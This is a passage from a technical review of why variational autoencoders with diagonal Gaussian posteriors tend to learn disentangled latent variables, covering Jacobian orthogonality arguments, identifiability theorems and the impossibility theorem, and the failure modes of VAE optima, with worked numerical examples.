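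The link to the posterior comes from asking which covariance maximises the ELBO for a given image. Changing Σ affects both terms of the objective. The derivative of the reconstruction term with respect to Σ is half the average second derivative of log p(x|z), by a known theorem about Gaussians. The derivative of the weighted KL term is (β/2)(I − Σ⁻¹). Setting the two equal, for a Gaussian decoder with mean d(z) and variance σ², gives the relation that Allen uses:

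Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) · E[ JᵀJ − (x − d(z))·H ], with z drawn from q(z|x)

The I comes from the prior. JᵀJ is large for latent variables that change the image a lot, and the encoder must encode those more precisely. The last term multiplies the reconstruction error, x − d(z), by H, the second derivatives of the decoder. For a linear decoder H is zero, and with β = 1 the relation becomes the formula for probabilistic PCA. β appears only in the product βσ², so increasing β here has the same effect as assuming noisier images.

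The full relation holds for the best Gaussian of any shape, but an encoder with a diagonal posterior can satisfy only its diagonal entries. Any off-diagonal entries on the right side of the relation are correlations that the encoder cannot represent, and they lower the ELBO, as the tilted ellipse did in the linear example. Training also adjusts the decoder, so it can raise the ELBO by shrinking those entries. This pushes the columns of J towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it, because the decoder must also reconstruct the images.

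If the white square whose position and width vary has slightly blurred edges, small movements change the brightness gradually. Moving its centre to the right darkens the pixels along the left edge and brightens those along the right edge, while widening it brightens both edges. The two edges' contributions to the dot product have opposite signs and cancel, so the columns for position and width are orthogonal. In the second decoder from that example, which mixes position and width, raising either latent variable mainly moves the square to the right, so its two columns are nearly parallel, with a cosine of about 0.96. A diagonal posterior therefore favours the disentangled decoder.

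The same calculation distinguishes between descriptions that a person might find equally natural. If one latent variable set the position of the square's left edge instead of its centre, widening the square would brighten only the right edge. The cosine between the columns would be about 0.71, so the objective favours centre and width over left edge and width. This preference depends on how the pixels change, not on whether the property has a name. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) draws a similar distinction for scientific images: the posterior covariance can align groups of similar images with the latent axes, but this alignment alone does not separate the physical factors.

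Rolínek and colleagues derived orthogonality differently, from the noise that the encoder adds to each latent variable. Once decoded, this noise causes an average squared error of about Σⱼ σⱼ²‖Jⱼ‖² in the image, where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the noise in latent variable j and ‖Jⱼ‖ is the length of column j of the decoder's Jacobian. Reducing every σⱼ would reduce the error but increase the KL term. Holding the KL term constant fixes the product of the σⱼ, so the lowest achievable error depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latent axes changes these lengths but not the volume that the columns span. For a given volume, the product of the lengths, and therefore the lowest achievable error, is smallest when the columns are orthogonal.

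Their worked example has a linear decoder with columns (4, −3, 5) and (1, 1, −1), which are nearly orthogonal. With the best choice of noise levels for each set of axes, the error is 24.5 on the original axes and 52.4 after a 45-degree rotation of the latent space, in units set by the KL term. The error is lower on the original axes because one latent variable affects the output much more than the other, so the encoder can encode it precisely and add more noise to the other. After the rotation, both variables affect the output about equally, so the encoder has to encode both fairly precisely.

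This argument assumes that each latent variable is either precise (σ² far below 1) or unused. If so, Rolínek and colleagues' simplified KL term should be close to the true one. On all five datasets they tested, it stayed within 3 per cent of the true one for more than 90 per cent of training.

### The "no cancellation" assumption

Even if the posterior relation holds exactly, it implies orthogonal columns only with a further assumption. The relation constrains an average of the difference between JᵀJ and the second-derivative term. JᵀJ could still have large off-diagonal entries if the second-derivative term had matching ones, or if they were positive at some codes and negative at others and so averaged to zero. Allen assumes that JᵀJ and the second-derivative term are each diagonal near the centre of the posterior, and calls this "no cancellation".

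The assumption is plausible for good reconstructions, since the second-derivative term contains the reconstruction error. Kumar and Poole left this term out of their earlier, approximate version of the relation, noting that second derivatives are almost always zero in networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, which are common in VAEs. But such a network still bends where its linear pieces meet, and a wide posterior can span several pieces. Allen supports the assumption mainly with earlier measurements, which found JᵀJ to be approximately diagonal on its own.

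Allen derives a second condition from this assumption, besides orthogonality, which is that the length of each column of J can depend only on that column's own latent variable. Allen proves that the two conditions together are equivalent to disentanglement, which he defines as factorisation of the density of the generated images. He then uses the conditions to prove an identifiability theorem.

The condition on column lengths is hard to meet, and the intended factors in dSprites, which include position and size, do not meet it exactly. A large square has longer edges than a small one, so moving it by one pixel changes more of the image. The column for position therefore gets longer as the square grows, even though it is orthogonal to the column for size.

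Equal column lengths leave the choice of axes undetermined, as equal variances do in the linear case. Horizontal and vertical movements of a square change the same number of pixels, so movements along the two diagonals would be just as orthogonal. Yet the early β-VAE on dSprites had separate latent variables for horizontal and vertical position. The prior may indirectly favour these axes. Positions in dSprites are spread evenly over a square region, while the latent variables have a Gaussian prior, so the decoder has to move the shape further for a step near the centre of the prior than for an equal step near its edge. At most codes the two columns then have different lengths, and diagonal axes again increase the loss.

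### Experiments that change the posterior

If the diagonal posterior selects the axes, a VAE with a more flexible posterior should lose them. Kumar and Poole first tested this on artificial two-dimensional data. They made the data by multiplying two latent variables by a matrix, applying a simple function such as tanh and adding slight noise. They then trained VAEs for different lengths of time and measured the angle between the true latent axes and the learned ones. With a diagonal posterior, the runs with a higher ELBO converged on a single orientation. Further tests indicated that a bias in the optimisation algorithm did not cause this.

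On MNIST, they used posteriors that allowed latent variables to correlate only within blocks of two or three. In many cases JᵀJ took on roughly the same block pattern, which suggests that the shape of the posterior influences the decoder. Allen cites their paper as evidence that orthogonal columns promote disentanglement, but its main experiments measured Jacobians, objective values and image quality, not disentanglement.

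Rolínek and colleagues compared a β-VAE whose encoder outputs a diagonal covariance matrix with a version that outputs a full covariance matrix, so that its objective has no preferred rotation. Their orthogonality measure is the distance between the decoder's locally preferred latent directions and the latent axes, with zero meaning perfect alignment. On dSprites, it was 0.76 for the diagonal β-VAE, 1.73 for the full-covariance version and 1.86 for a random decoder, so removing the diagonal constraint left almost no alignment. Across repeated runs of the diagonal β-VAE, those with better alignment also tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

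On MNIST, the decoder's distance from orthogonality was 1.59 for a standard VAE, 1.93 for a full-covariance β-VAE and 2.11 for a random decoder. The standard VAE's diagonal posterior brought the decoder closer to orthogonal there too, but the decoder remained far from orthogonal.

Allen repeated the comparison on dSprites with ten latent variables, several values of β and five runs of each model. With diagonal posteriors, as β increased, the MIG broadly rose and the terms in the posterior relation became closer to diagonal. With full posteriors, there was no clear trend. This fits the explanation, although β could affect disentanglement and diagonality separately.

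Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, made a more drastic change by replacing the diagonal Gaussian posterior of a β-VAE with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. They kept the rest of the model and the training procedure the same. Disentanglement fell on both datasets. A flexible posterior can match the true one more closely, so if independence in the latent space were all that mattered, disentanglement should have improved, or at least not fallen. Each of their figures below is an average over ten seeds.

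| Experiment | Score | Diagonal posterior | Flexible posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolínek and colleagues, dSprites | A variant of the MIG | 0.33 | 0.12 (full Gaussian) |
| Simon and colleagues, dSprites | MIG | 0.107 | 0.044 (flow) |
| Simon and colleagues, dSprites | DCI | 0.188 | 0.098 (flow) |
| Simon and colleagues, Shapes3D | MIG | 0.228 | 0.062 (flow) |
| Simon and colleagues, Shapes3D | DCI | 0.535 | 0.184 (flow) |

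On dSprites, the MIG of the β-VAE runs had a standard deviation of 0.071, larger than the drop of 0.063, and their average was already low compared with the 0.24 reported elsewhere. But all five scores that Simon and colleagues used fell on both datasets, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

A flow can add correlations, but it can also produce curved posteriors or posteriors with several peaks, so the loss of orthogonality may not be the only cause of the drop in that experiment. Rolínek and colleagues' full-covariance Gaussian is a cleaner test because it adds only correlations, and its disentanglement score fell by a similar proportion.

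Together, these experiments are good evidence that the diagonal posterior causes much of the disentanglement on simple images. They do not show whether it has less influence on photographs, because all the disentanglement scores come from computer-generated data.

A preference for particular axes does not guarantee that every training run will find them. Locatello and colleagues found large differences between random seeds. Kumar and Poole point out that these differences do not contradict their own uniqueness result, which applies only to the best possible solution, whereas runs may stop at worse ones.

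### Why independence is not enough

Chen and colleagues earlier attributed disentanglement to the penalty on total correlation instead. Simon and colleagues argue that this explanation is incomplete, because normalizing flows are subject to the same penalty and do not generally disentangle.

A flow used as a generative model maps each image x to exactly one code z of the same dimension, and training maximises the exact likelihood under a standard Gaussian prior. If q(z) is the distribution of the codes over the whole dataset, the average training loss is

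average of −log p(x) = entropy of the data + total correlation of q(z) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

The entropy of the data is constant, so training can reduce only the other two terms. Both are zero when the codes follow a standard Gaussian, and both stay zero if all the codes are then rotated. A flow can therefore make its latent variables independent while each one still mixes several factors. Unlike a VAE, a flow has no posterior with a fixed shape to make one rotation better than another.

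Simon and colleagues tested whether favouring orthogonality helps flows recover the factors behind the data. They generated artificial data with three, six or nine factors, using functions whose Jacobians have orthogonal columns, and trained 720 flows on them, half with an added penalty on non-orthogonal columns. All the flows fitted the data about equally well. Those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it did much better and often recovered them almost perfectly. The results were similar when the factors were statistically dependent. The experiment tests the mechanism, but it does not show how often real images satisfy the orthogonality assumption, because the data were designed to satisfy it.

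The result agrees with Galperin and Köthe's experiment on CelebA, in which an invertible network learned repeatable features only when trained with a penalty that favours particular axes.

Independence still seems to help once a VAE has a diagonal posterior. On dSprites, Simon and colleagues measured MIGs of 0.164 for FactorVAE and 0.178 for β-TCVAE, which penalise total correlation more heavily, compared with 0.107 for the β-VAE. They conclude that disentanglement in VAEs needs both an independent prior, which shapes the codes across the whole dataset, and a diagonal posterior, which shapes how the decoder responds around each code.

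### Disputes over the theory

Researchers largely agree that the diagonal posterior matters, but not on how to prove it. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, analysed VAEs whose decoder noise is close to zero. Their main theorem states that, when the encoder is as good as possible for a given decoder, the ELBO approaches

log p(x) − ( Σⱼ log ‖Jⱼ‖ − log |det J| )

The expression in brackets compares the product of the column lengths with the volume they span. It is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise, so maximising the ELBO penalises non-orthogonal columns. For a linear decoder whose JᵀJ has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, the penalty is ½ ln(6.25/4), or 0.22 nats, as in the worked example.

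Allen considers the published proof invalid and lists three errors:

- One step uses the inequality |‖a‖² − ‖b‖²| ≤ ‖a − b‖², which is false. For a = 2 and b = 1, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1.
- Another step bounds the square of a difference by the sum of two squares and omits the cross term.
- A later step drops a constant that limits the decoder's second and higher derivatives, without justifying the omission.

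The objection to the inequality is correct, as the numbers show. The missing cross term is less serious, because doubling the right-hand side makes that inequality true without changing how fast an error bound would shrink. The theorem may still be true despite its invalid proof, and Reizinger and colleagues also have numerical evidence for it. They fixed a decoder with non-orthogonal columns and trained only the encoder. As they reduced the noise step by step, the ELBO approached the log-likelihood minus the predicted penalty, rather than the log-likelihood itself.

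It is unclear how far the theorem applies to ordinary VAEs. It requires the data to have as many dimensions as the latent space, but an image has thousands of pixels and a typical benchmark model has ten latent variables. It also requires very little noise, but β-VAEs often disentangle better when β is higher, which amounts to assuming more noise. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

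They also trained a VAE on images of coloured shapes. The four latent variables of the best model had correlations between 0.933 and 0.996 with the true horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. This is weaker evidence that the diagonal posterior favours the correct axes than it appears, because they replaced the Gaussian prior with a Beta prior, which changes under rotation and could have favoured those axes by itself.

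Allen also objects that orthogonality does not guarantee disentanglement, because the condition on column lengths must hold too. Simon and colleagues also consider orthogonality insufficient, but they add a condition on the range of the factors. They cite both Reizinger and colleagues and Allen as having proved that a diagonal posterior leads to an orthogonal Jacobian, so that step of their explanation depends on a disputed proof and on an argument that assumes no cancellation. Their experiments do not depend on the proof or the argument.

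In *Why do Variational Autoencoders Really Promote Disentanglement?*, Bhowal, Soni and Rambhatla (2024) object to Rolínek and colleagues' assumption that the decoder is linear near each code. They model it locally as a matrix followed by a nonlinear function, and derive that the columns of the matrix are orthogonal, although those of the whole decoder generally are not. They also argue that the diagonal posterior is not the only cause of disentanglement, because the reconstruction loss also promotes it when constrained by the KL term.

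Their measurements support part of this criticism. On dSprites, the error of a locally linear approximation was 0.47 for a standard VAE and 0.84 for a β-VAE, so the approximation was worse for the model that usually disentangles better. Adding a nonlinear function reduced these errors only to 0.42 and 0.78, and a more flexible approximation would normally fit somewhat better anyway. For the β-VAE on MPI3D, the error rose from 0.52 to 0.80.

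Allen replies that there is no unique way to split a function into a linear and a nonlinear part. Multiplying the linear part's matrix by an invertible matrix and building the inverse into the nonlinear function leaves the decoder unchanged but can make orthogonal columns non-orthogonal. The theorem's orthogonality result therefore means little without a rule for choosing the split. The decoder's Jacobian does not depend on the split.

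The criticism of assuming local linearity also applies less to Allen than to Rolínek and colleagues, because the posterior relation averages over the whole posterior and holds for curved decoders. Allen's argument instead assumes that the curvature term does not cancel the off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ. This assumption is hardest to justify when posteriors are wide, as in a β-VAE with a high β.

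## Can unlabelled data determine the true factors?

A diagonal posterior makes a VAE favour some latent axes over others, but those axes need not match the factors that generated the data. Whether unlabelled data can reveal those factors depends on whether the class of models is identifiable, meaning that any two models in it that generate the same distribution of data also have the same latent variables, apart from their order and scale. If the decoder can be any function, the class is not identifiable from any dataset, simple or complex. Several theorems prove identifiability under certain restrictions on how the factors may change the image.

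### The impossibility theorem

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues concerns a latent vector z with at least two components, drawn independently from distributions that have densities. They prove that infinitely many invertible functions f map the latent space to itself in such a way that:

- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- changing any one component of z changes every component of f(z), almost everywhere.

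For any decoder g, we can build a second decoder that undoes f before applying g, so that ĝ(ẑ) = g(f⁻¹(ẑ)). Both decoders receive latent variables from the same prior and generate the same images with the same probabilities. A latent variable that controls only horizontal position in g has no counterpart in ĝ, where every latent variable affects every factor. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the two decoders, so if it disentangles the latent variables of one, it entangles those of the other. More images would not help, because both decoders generate the same distribution of images.

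For two Gaussian latent variables, f can be a rotation, like the one that mixed the white square's position and width. A rotation works because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin. Uniform latent variables are less obvious, since rotating a unit square by 45 degrees produces a diamond. The following steps avoid this problem:

1. Convert each uniform variable u into a Gaussian one, a = Φ⁻¹(u), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below a.
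2. Rotate the Gaussian variables.
3. Convert each result back into a uniform variable with Φ.

The variables remain independent at every step. Suppose a white square moves around a black image, with its horizontal and vertical positions uniform between 0 and 1. The table shows a 45-degree rotation applied to two images that differ only in horizontal position.

| Step | First image | Second image |
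|---|---|---|
| True positions (horizontal, vertical) | 0.900, 0.600 | 0.500, 0.600 |
| Converted to Gaussians | 1.282, 0.253 | 0.000, 0.253 |
| Rotated | 1.085, 0.727 | 0.179, −0.179 |
| Converted back | 0.861, 0.766 | 0.571, 0.429 |

The horizontal movement has changed both new latent variables. Across all images they are still uniform and independent, so their distribution does not show that they mix the two positions. Rotating by any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees has the same effect. For other continuous distributions, each variable's own cumulative distribution function replaces Φ in the conversions.

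### The older result

The theorem has a precursor in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from several microphones in one room. If the mixing is linear and at most one signal is Gaussian, the mixtures determine the signals up to order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness Results* (1999) that this is no longer true when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function.

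One of their two constructions, the Darmois construction, turns any pair of continuous measurements into independent variables. It replaces x₁ with the proportion of data points that have a smaller x₁. Then, among data points with the same x₁, it replaces x₂ with the proportion that have a smaller x₂. The resulting variables are independent and uniform whatever produced the data, so finding independent latent variables is no evidence that they are the true ones.

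The other construction swirls the latent space by rotating points in the unit square about a fixed interior point. The angle of rotation depends on a point's distance from this centre and falls to zero before the edge of the square. Uniformly distributed points stay uniformly distributed, but inside the swirl each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

According to *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), the newer theorem, unlike the 1999 result, allows noise in the decoder and does not require the data and latent space to have the same dimension. It also shows that the alternative latent variables are completely entangled with the original ones, whereas the 1999 result established only that alternative solutions exist.

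### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to simple and complex images alike, so it cannot by itself explain why VAEs do better on simple ones. An explanation must start from something that differs between the datasets and that the theorem does not restrict.

Locatello and colleagues state that the theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and that real ones may have structure a method could exploit. They call for inductive biases in both the model and the data. These biases also have to match, so that the model tends towards the kind of solution that produced the data.

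The theorem also compares models by likelihood, whereas a VAE maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. Two models that the theorem treats as equivalent can therefore have different training losses, as the rotated and unrotated linear models did.

Finally, the entangled decoder ĝ must be a function that the model can use. For the moving square, the columns of the true decoder Jacobian are orthogonal and equally long. For the entangled decoder from the table, the cosine between the two Jacobian columns at the first image is about −0.66. A rule that allowed only decoders with orthogonal Jacobian columns would exclude it, even though it fits the data perfectly. Most of the positive results similarly restrict the decoder Jacobian J.

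### Local isometry

The strictest of these restrictions is local isometry, JᵀJ = I, which means that a small step in the latent space changes the image by the same amount in every direction and from every starting point. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) proved that the factors can be recovered from unlimited data if local isometry holds and the factors are independent and sufficiently non-Gaussian.

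The proof also gives a method for recovering the factors. An algorithm called Hessian eigenmaps finds each image's nearest neighbours, describes each neighbourhood by its principal directions, and fits the neighbourhoods together into a single map. Under local isometry, the coordinates of this map are a linear mixture of the true factors. Linear ICA then separates the mixture, which is why the factors must not be Gaussian. The theorem also allows each factor to be stretched unevenly, so it holds whether we describe the square by its horizontal position or by the logarithm of that position.

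Horan and colleagues tested the method on realistic pictures of faces, cats, horses, cars, churches and rooms. They made the pictures with the image generator StyleGAN2, varying two properties at a time, such as a cat's pose and fur colour. For one set of cats, the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.39 for an autoencoder that favours low-dimensional codes. Across the eight realistic sets, the method consistently recovered the factors, while the ordinary autoencoders, including a β-VAE, did no better than PCA.

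This is good evidence that rich texture does not prevent unsupervised disentanglement. It is weaker evidence about VAEs, because Horan and colleagues did not tune the baselines exhaustively and one VAE's posterior collapsed. The task was also easier than most real ones, because each set contained 3,000 images for only two factors, and those factors were directions that PCA had already found in the generator's internal code.

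Latent variables that satisfy local isometry can describe any smooth family of images to any desired accuracy. The stronger assumption is that these variables match the factors a person wants.

### Conformal maps

A conformal map preserves angles but may change distances. Its Jacobian satisfies JᵀJ = λ²I, where λ can vary from image to image. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved that conformal decoders are identifiable for three or more independent factors if at most one is Gaussian and the distributions are reasonably smooth. For two factors, their proof instead requires each factor to have a bounded range and a density that is positive and finite throughout that range.

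The proof for three or more factors relies on a theorem by Liouville. In three or more dimensions, the only conformal maps from space to itself are combinations of shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and inversions, which swap the inside and outside of a sphere. Two conformal decoders that fit the same data can differ only by such a map, and the factors' independence rules out any map that would mix them.

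A white square shows how these restrictions differ. If its side is s and its edges are slightly blurred, moving an edge by a small distance changes the image by a squared amount proportional to the length of the edge and the square of the distance. Adding up the four edges gives the squared lengths of the Jacobian's columns, in units set by the blur:

| Factor | Squared column length |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 2s |
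| Vertical position | 2s |
| Size (side length, with the centre fixed) | s |
| Orientation | s³/3 |

All four columns are orthogonal. If only position varies, s is constant and the decoder is locally isometric, up to a fixed scale. If size varies too, the column lengths change but their ratios do not, so the decoder is conformal once the size axis is rescaled. An extension of Buchholz and colleagues' theorem covers this case. If orientation also varies, the columns remain orthogonal but their length ratios change, because rotation changes more pixels relative to movement as the square gets larger.

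### Orthogonal columns

Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues proposed orthogonality as a principle in *Independent Mechanism Analysis, a New Concept?* (2021). They started from the idea in causal research that a system's mechanisms should not carry information about one another. For a decoder, this means each factor should change the data in a direction orthogonal to the others, so JᵀJ should be diagonal. They measured departures from diagonality with the quantity that Reizinger and colleagues later derived as a penalty in the VAE objective. They showed that, in specific settings, the principle rules out known spurious solutions of nonlinear ICA, including some that use the Darmois construction.

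Orthogonality and independence do not always determine the factors, however. Suppose each data point is drawn from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, and so are its distance from the centre and its angle. Both descriptions also have orthogonal Jacobian columns, so the two conditions cannot determine which description is the true one. Buchholz and colleagues proved more generally that orthogonal decoders can generate any smooth rotation-invariant distribution from independent factors. In three dimensions, for example, latitude and longitude can be measured about any axis without changing the distribution of the data.

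Allen cites this work as proof that orthogonal decoders are not identifiable. That is correct for the whole class, but Buchholz and colleagues treat their counterexamples as exceptional and conjecture that typical orthogonal decoders are identifiable. They prove a weaker property. If the decoder is known near the edge of the latent space, any gradual deformation of it in the interior either changes the distribution of the data or makes some columns non-orthogonal. This excludes the swirls of Hyvärinen and Pajunen, but not a separate spurious solution that no gradual deformation can reach.

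| Restriction on the decoder | Condition | Are the independent factors identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | J is constant | Yes, if at most one is Gaussian |
| Local isometry | JᵀJ = I | Yes, if they are sufficiently non-Gaussian |
| Conformal | JᵀJ = λ²I | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Orthogonal columns | JᵀJ is diagonal | Not always; conjectured for typical cases |
| Volume-preserving | det J = 1 | No |
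| None | None | No |

The number of constraints partly explains the pattern. With ten latent variables, a conformal map must satisfy 54 equations at every point, an orthogonal map 45, and a volume-preserving map only one.

### Allen's theorem

Allen's identifiability theorem gives conditions under which a VAE's decoder recovers the true independent components up to order and sign. The decoder and the true generating function must both have Jacobians with orthogonal columns, and the length of each column must depend only on that column's own latent variable. Allen equates these two constraints with disentanglement. The two functions must also produce the same density of noise-free images. Finally, the matrix of second derivatives of the log density, taken along the surface that the images form, must have distinct eigenvalues almost everywhere.

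The argument requires the density to be a product of one-dimensional densities. Its logarithm is then a sum, so the second-derivative matrix of the log density is diagonal in the coordinates of the true components, and the directions of those components are its eigenvectors. Any decoder that matches the density gives the same matrix, which has only one set of eigenvectors if its eigenvalues are distinct.

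In the linear example with variances of 4 and 1, the eigenvalues are −1/4 and −1, so the axes are unique. If both variances are 1, the eigenvalues are equal and the theorem does not apply. This matches the earlier result that rotating the axes does not change the training objective when the variances are equal.

Allen's two constraints are close to local isometry. If each column's length depends only on its own latent variable, that variable can be rescaled to measure how far it moves the image. Then JᵀJ = I, which is the case that Horan and colleagues cover. Allen's theorem covers Gaussian factors with different variances, which Horan and colleagues' theorem excludes. But it does not cover a moving square whose positions are uniformly distributed, which Horan and colleagues' theorem does. The logarithm of a uniform density is constant, so every second derivative is zero and the eigenvalues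 are equal.

The conformal theorem covers a square that varies in both position and size, but the other two theorems do not. No single theorem therefore explains the results on simple images. Allen's theorem also has constraints that a VAE is guaranteed to meet only under the "no cancellation" assumption.

### Dependent factors

Simon and colleagues drop the constraint on column lengths. In one of their two propositions, they also drop the requirement that the factors be independent. Both propositions assume that the decoder is invertible and very smooth and that its columns are orthogonal.

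- Proposition 1 covers independent factors, of which at most one may be Gaussian.
- Proposition 2 covers dependent factors, as long as each has a bounded range and every combination of their values is possible.

The condition on combinations concerns which combinations of factor values can occur, not how often they occur. If one factor is 1 in 90 per cent of the cases in which another is 1, and 0 in the other 10 per cent, the two are strongly dependent but can still be told apart. Two factors that always have the same value cannot be told apart.

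Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a ball on a rectangular field. Its horizontal and vertical coordinates can take every combination of values within their ranges, but its distance from the centre and its angle cannot, because the ball is only at the greatest distance in a corner. The condition therefore selects the horizontal and vertical coordinates, even if they are correlated.

Their proof starts from this box of possible values. If two decoders fit the same data, a function converts the latent variables of one into those of the other. This function maps a box onto a box, so it must send faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Along each edge, orthogonality then forces the column directions of the two decoders to agree, up to order and sign.

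Agreement along the edges does not imply agreement inside the box, so both propositions also need a condition on the rotation that relates the column directions of one decoder to those of the other. If that rotation does not change, to any order, when the latent variables vary one at a time from some point, it must not change when they vary together either. For example, a rotation by the angle u₁u₂ breaks this condition at the origin, because the angle is zero whenever u₁ or u₂ is zero but not when both are nonzero. With this condition, agreement at one corner extends to the whole box.

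Simon and colleagues defend the condition as part of what makes factors separate, because an effect that appeared only when two factors varied together would belong to neither. That is a reasonable definition, but the proof relies heavily on the condition. It restricts how any two candidate decoders may differ, which is close to what has to be proved in an identifiability theorem. It is also hard to check for a real dataset, since it involves every decoder in the class and not only the true one.

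They present the propositions as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But the propositions are compatible with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem places no restriction on the decoder.

### The flow experiments

Simon and colleagues tested these propositions by training 720 normalizing flows, half of them with a penalty on non-orthogonal Jacobian columns, using the measure from independent mechanism analysis. The factors were either independent and uniform or strongly dependent but with every combination of values possible. The generating functions were either conformal or more general functions with orthogonal Jacobian columns.

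They scored the flows by the correlation between learned and true factors, and by a distance that is zero only when the learned factors match the true ones up to order and rescaling. Only the penalised flows recovered the factors well, and they did so even when the functions were not conformal.

The penalty encourages orthogonality but does not enforce the condition on joint variation. Its success therefore suggests that spurious orthogonal solutions are rare in data like these, or that training seldom reaches them, which fits Buchholz and colleagues' conjecture. The test was small, though, because each data point was a list of at most nine numbers, not an image. Simon and colleagues consider it an open problem to enforce orthogonality efficiently in high dimensions.

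A further test used latent spaces that were not boxes. The flows recovered the factors only up to the symmetries of the space. For instance, a disc looks the same after any rotation, so its shape cannot determine the axes.

### Do the theorems contradict one another?

Allen's theorem allows every latent variable to be Gaussian, but Simon and colleagues' first proposition allows at most one. The difference is easiest to see with a linear decoder. Suppose two standard Gaussian latent variables move the data in perpendicular directions, one twice as far as the other. Rotating the latent axes by 45 degrees keeps the latent variables independent, but the decoder's columns are no longer perpendicular (their cosine is 0.6). Requiring orthogonal columns therefore excludes the rotated decoder, even though both latent variables are Gaussian.

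If both latent variables moved the data equally far, the columns would stay orthogonal after the rotation, and only a non-Gaussian distribution could determine the axes. Allen excludes this case by requiring distinct eigenvalues, and Simon and colleagues exclude it by limiting the number of Gaussian factors. In their proof, too, any remaining rotation can mix only factors whose columns have the same length everywhere.

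The two results also cover different decoders. Simon and colleagues require that, as one factor approaches the end of its range, the other factors still affect the data and the data stay bounded. A linear decoder with Gaussian latent variables, the model that best illustrates Allen's theorem, falls outside Simon and colleagues' proposition because its output grows without limit.

The same requirement rules out Buchholz and colleagues' counterexample. When the distance from the centre is zero, changing the angle has no effect, so distance and angle are not an acceptable pair of factors. Buchholz and colleagues had noted this weakness themselves: their function stops being invertible if the edges of the latent space are included. Allen instead excludes the counterexample with the constraint on column lengths, which it violates because the column for the angle gets longer as the distance grows.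 Allen also mentions the use of a noisy model as a difference from Buchholz and colleagues, but the identifiability proof compares noise-free densities, so the extra constraint is the difference that matters in the proof.

All these positive results assume that different values of the latent variables produce different images. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026) objects that this makes ICA unsuitable for data with a more complicated topology, such as a loop. It argues that disentanglement is a local property, describing how a single data point responds to small latent changes, and so does not require the whole decoder to be invertible. The objection applies even to dSprites, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. Several orientations therefore produce the same image, and none of the theorems guarantees that a VAE will recover the square's orientation.

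## What happens when real data do not fit the VAE's assumptions?

The identifiability theorems describe what a model can learn from unlabelled data under ideal conditions. A VAE also assumes that images come from a fixed number of independent, continuous latent variables, and that its encoder can describe each image with a diagonal Gaussian. Real images can violate all of these assumptions. The VAE may then generate the right distribution of images from latent variables that are not the true factors, or it may generate the wrong distribution.

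Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders*, separate the two by splitting the objective. With β = 1, and apart from a constant, maximising the average ELBO means minimising

KL( data ‖ model ) + average of KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The first term is zero when the model generates the data distribution, and the second is zero when the encoder matches the true posterior. Training minimises their sum, so the model with the best ELBO can differ from the one that generated the data.

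### A perfect fit with the wrong latent variables

*Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) gives the simplest example. The data follow x = Az + b + noise, with a standard Gaussian prior on z.

Suppose each data point records the positions of a white square's left and right edges, measured from their averages, so b = 0. The true factors are the position of the left edge, z₁, and the width, z₂. The right edge is then at z₁ + z₂, so the columns of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Let the noise variance be 0.1.

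1. The inverse covariance of the true posterior is I + AᵀA/0.1, which has 21 and 11 on the diagonal and 10 off it. Given the data, the two latent variables have a correlation of about −0.66.
2. The best diagonal Gaussian misses this posterior by ½ ln(21 × 11 / 131), or about 0.28 nats per data point.
3. Now replace A with A′ = AV, where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of AᵀA. V only rotates the latent space, so the distribution of the data stays the same.
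4. The new inverse covariance is diagonal, with entries of about 27.2 and 4.8. The encoder can match it exactly, and the cost falls to zero.

A′ therefore has a higher ELBO than the model that generated the data. Raising the first new latent variable by one unit moves the left edge by 0.85 and the right edge by 1.38, so the square both moves and widens. This failure arises because the columns of A are not orthogonal, although Yacoby and colleagues give the condition as A not being diagonal.

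The same preference helps when the true factors are the square's centre and width, so whether it helps or harms depends on which factors generated the data. When it harms, training more models and keeping the one with the highest ELBO would not help, because the wrong model has the highest ELBO.

### A better ELBO with a worse fit

In that example, a rotation simplified the posterior without changing the fit. The first Yacoby paper also includes a linear model whose decoder matrix must be lower triangular, so the matrix cannot be rotated freely. The true model had a loss of 0.532, all of it from the second term. The model with the best ELBO had a loss of 0.196, but the data it generated had a visibly different distribution from the true model's.

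For neural network decoders, the second paper gives two conditions under which the model with the best ELBO misfits the data. First, the true posterior must be hard for the encoder to match on a large share of the data. Second, no other decoder that fits the data can have much simpler posteriors. If only the first condition holds, the VAE can fit the data perfectly by using a decoder with much simpler posteriors, but it then learns the wrong latent variables.

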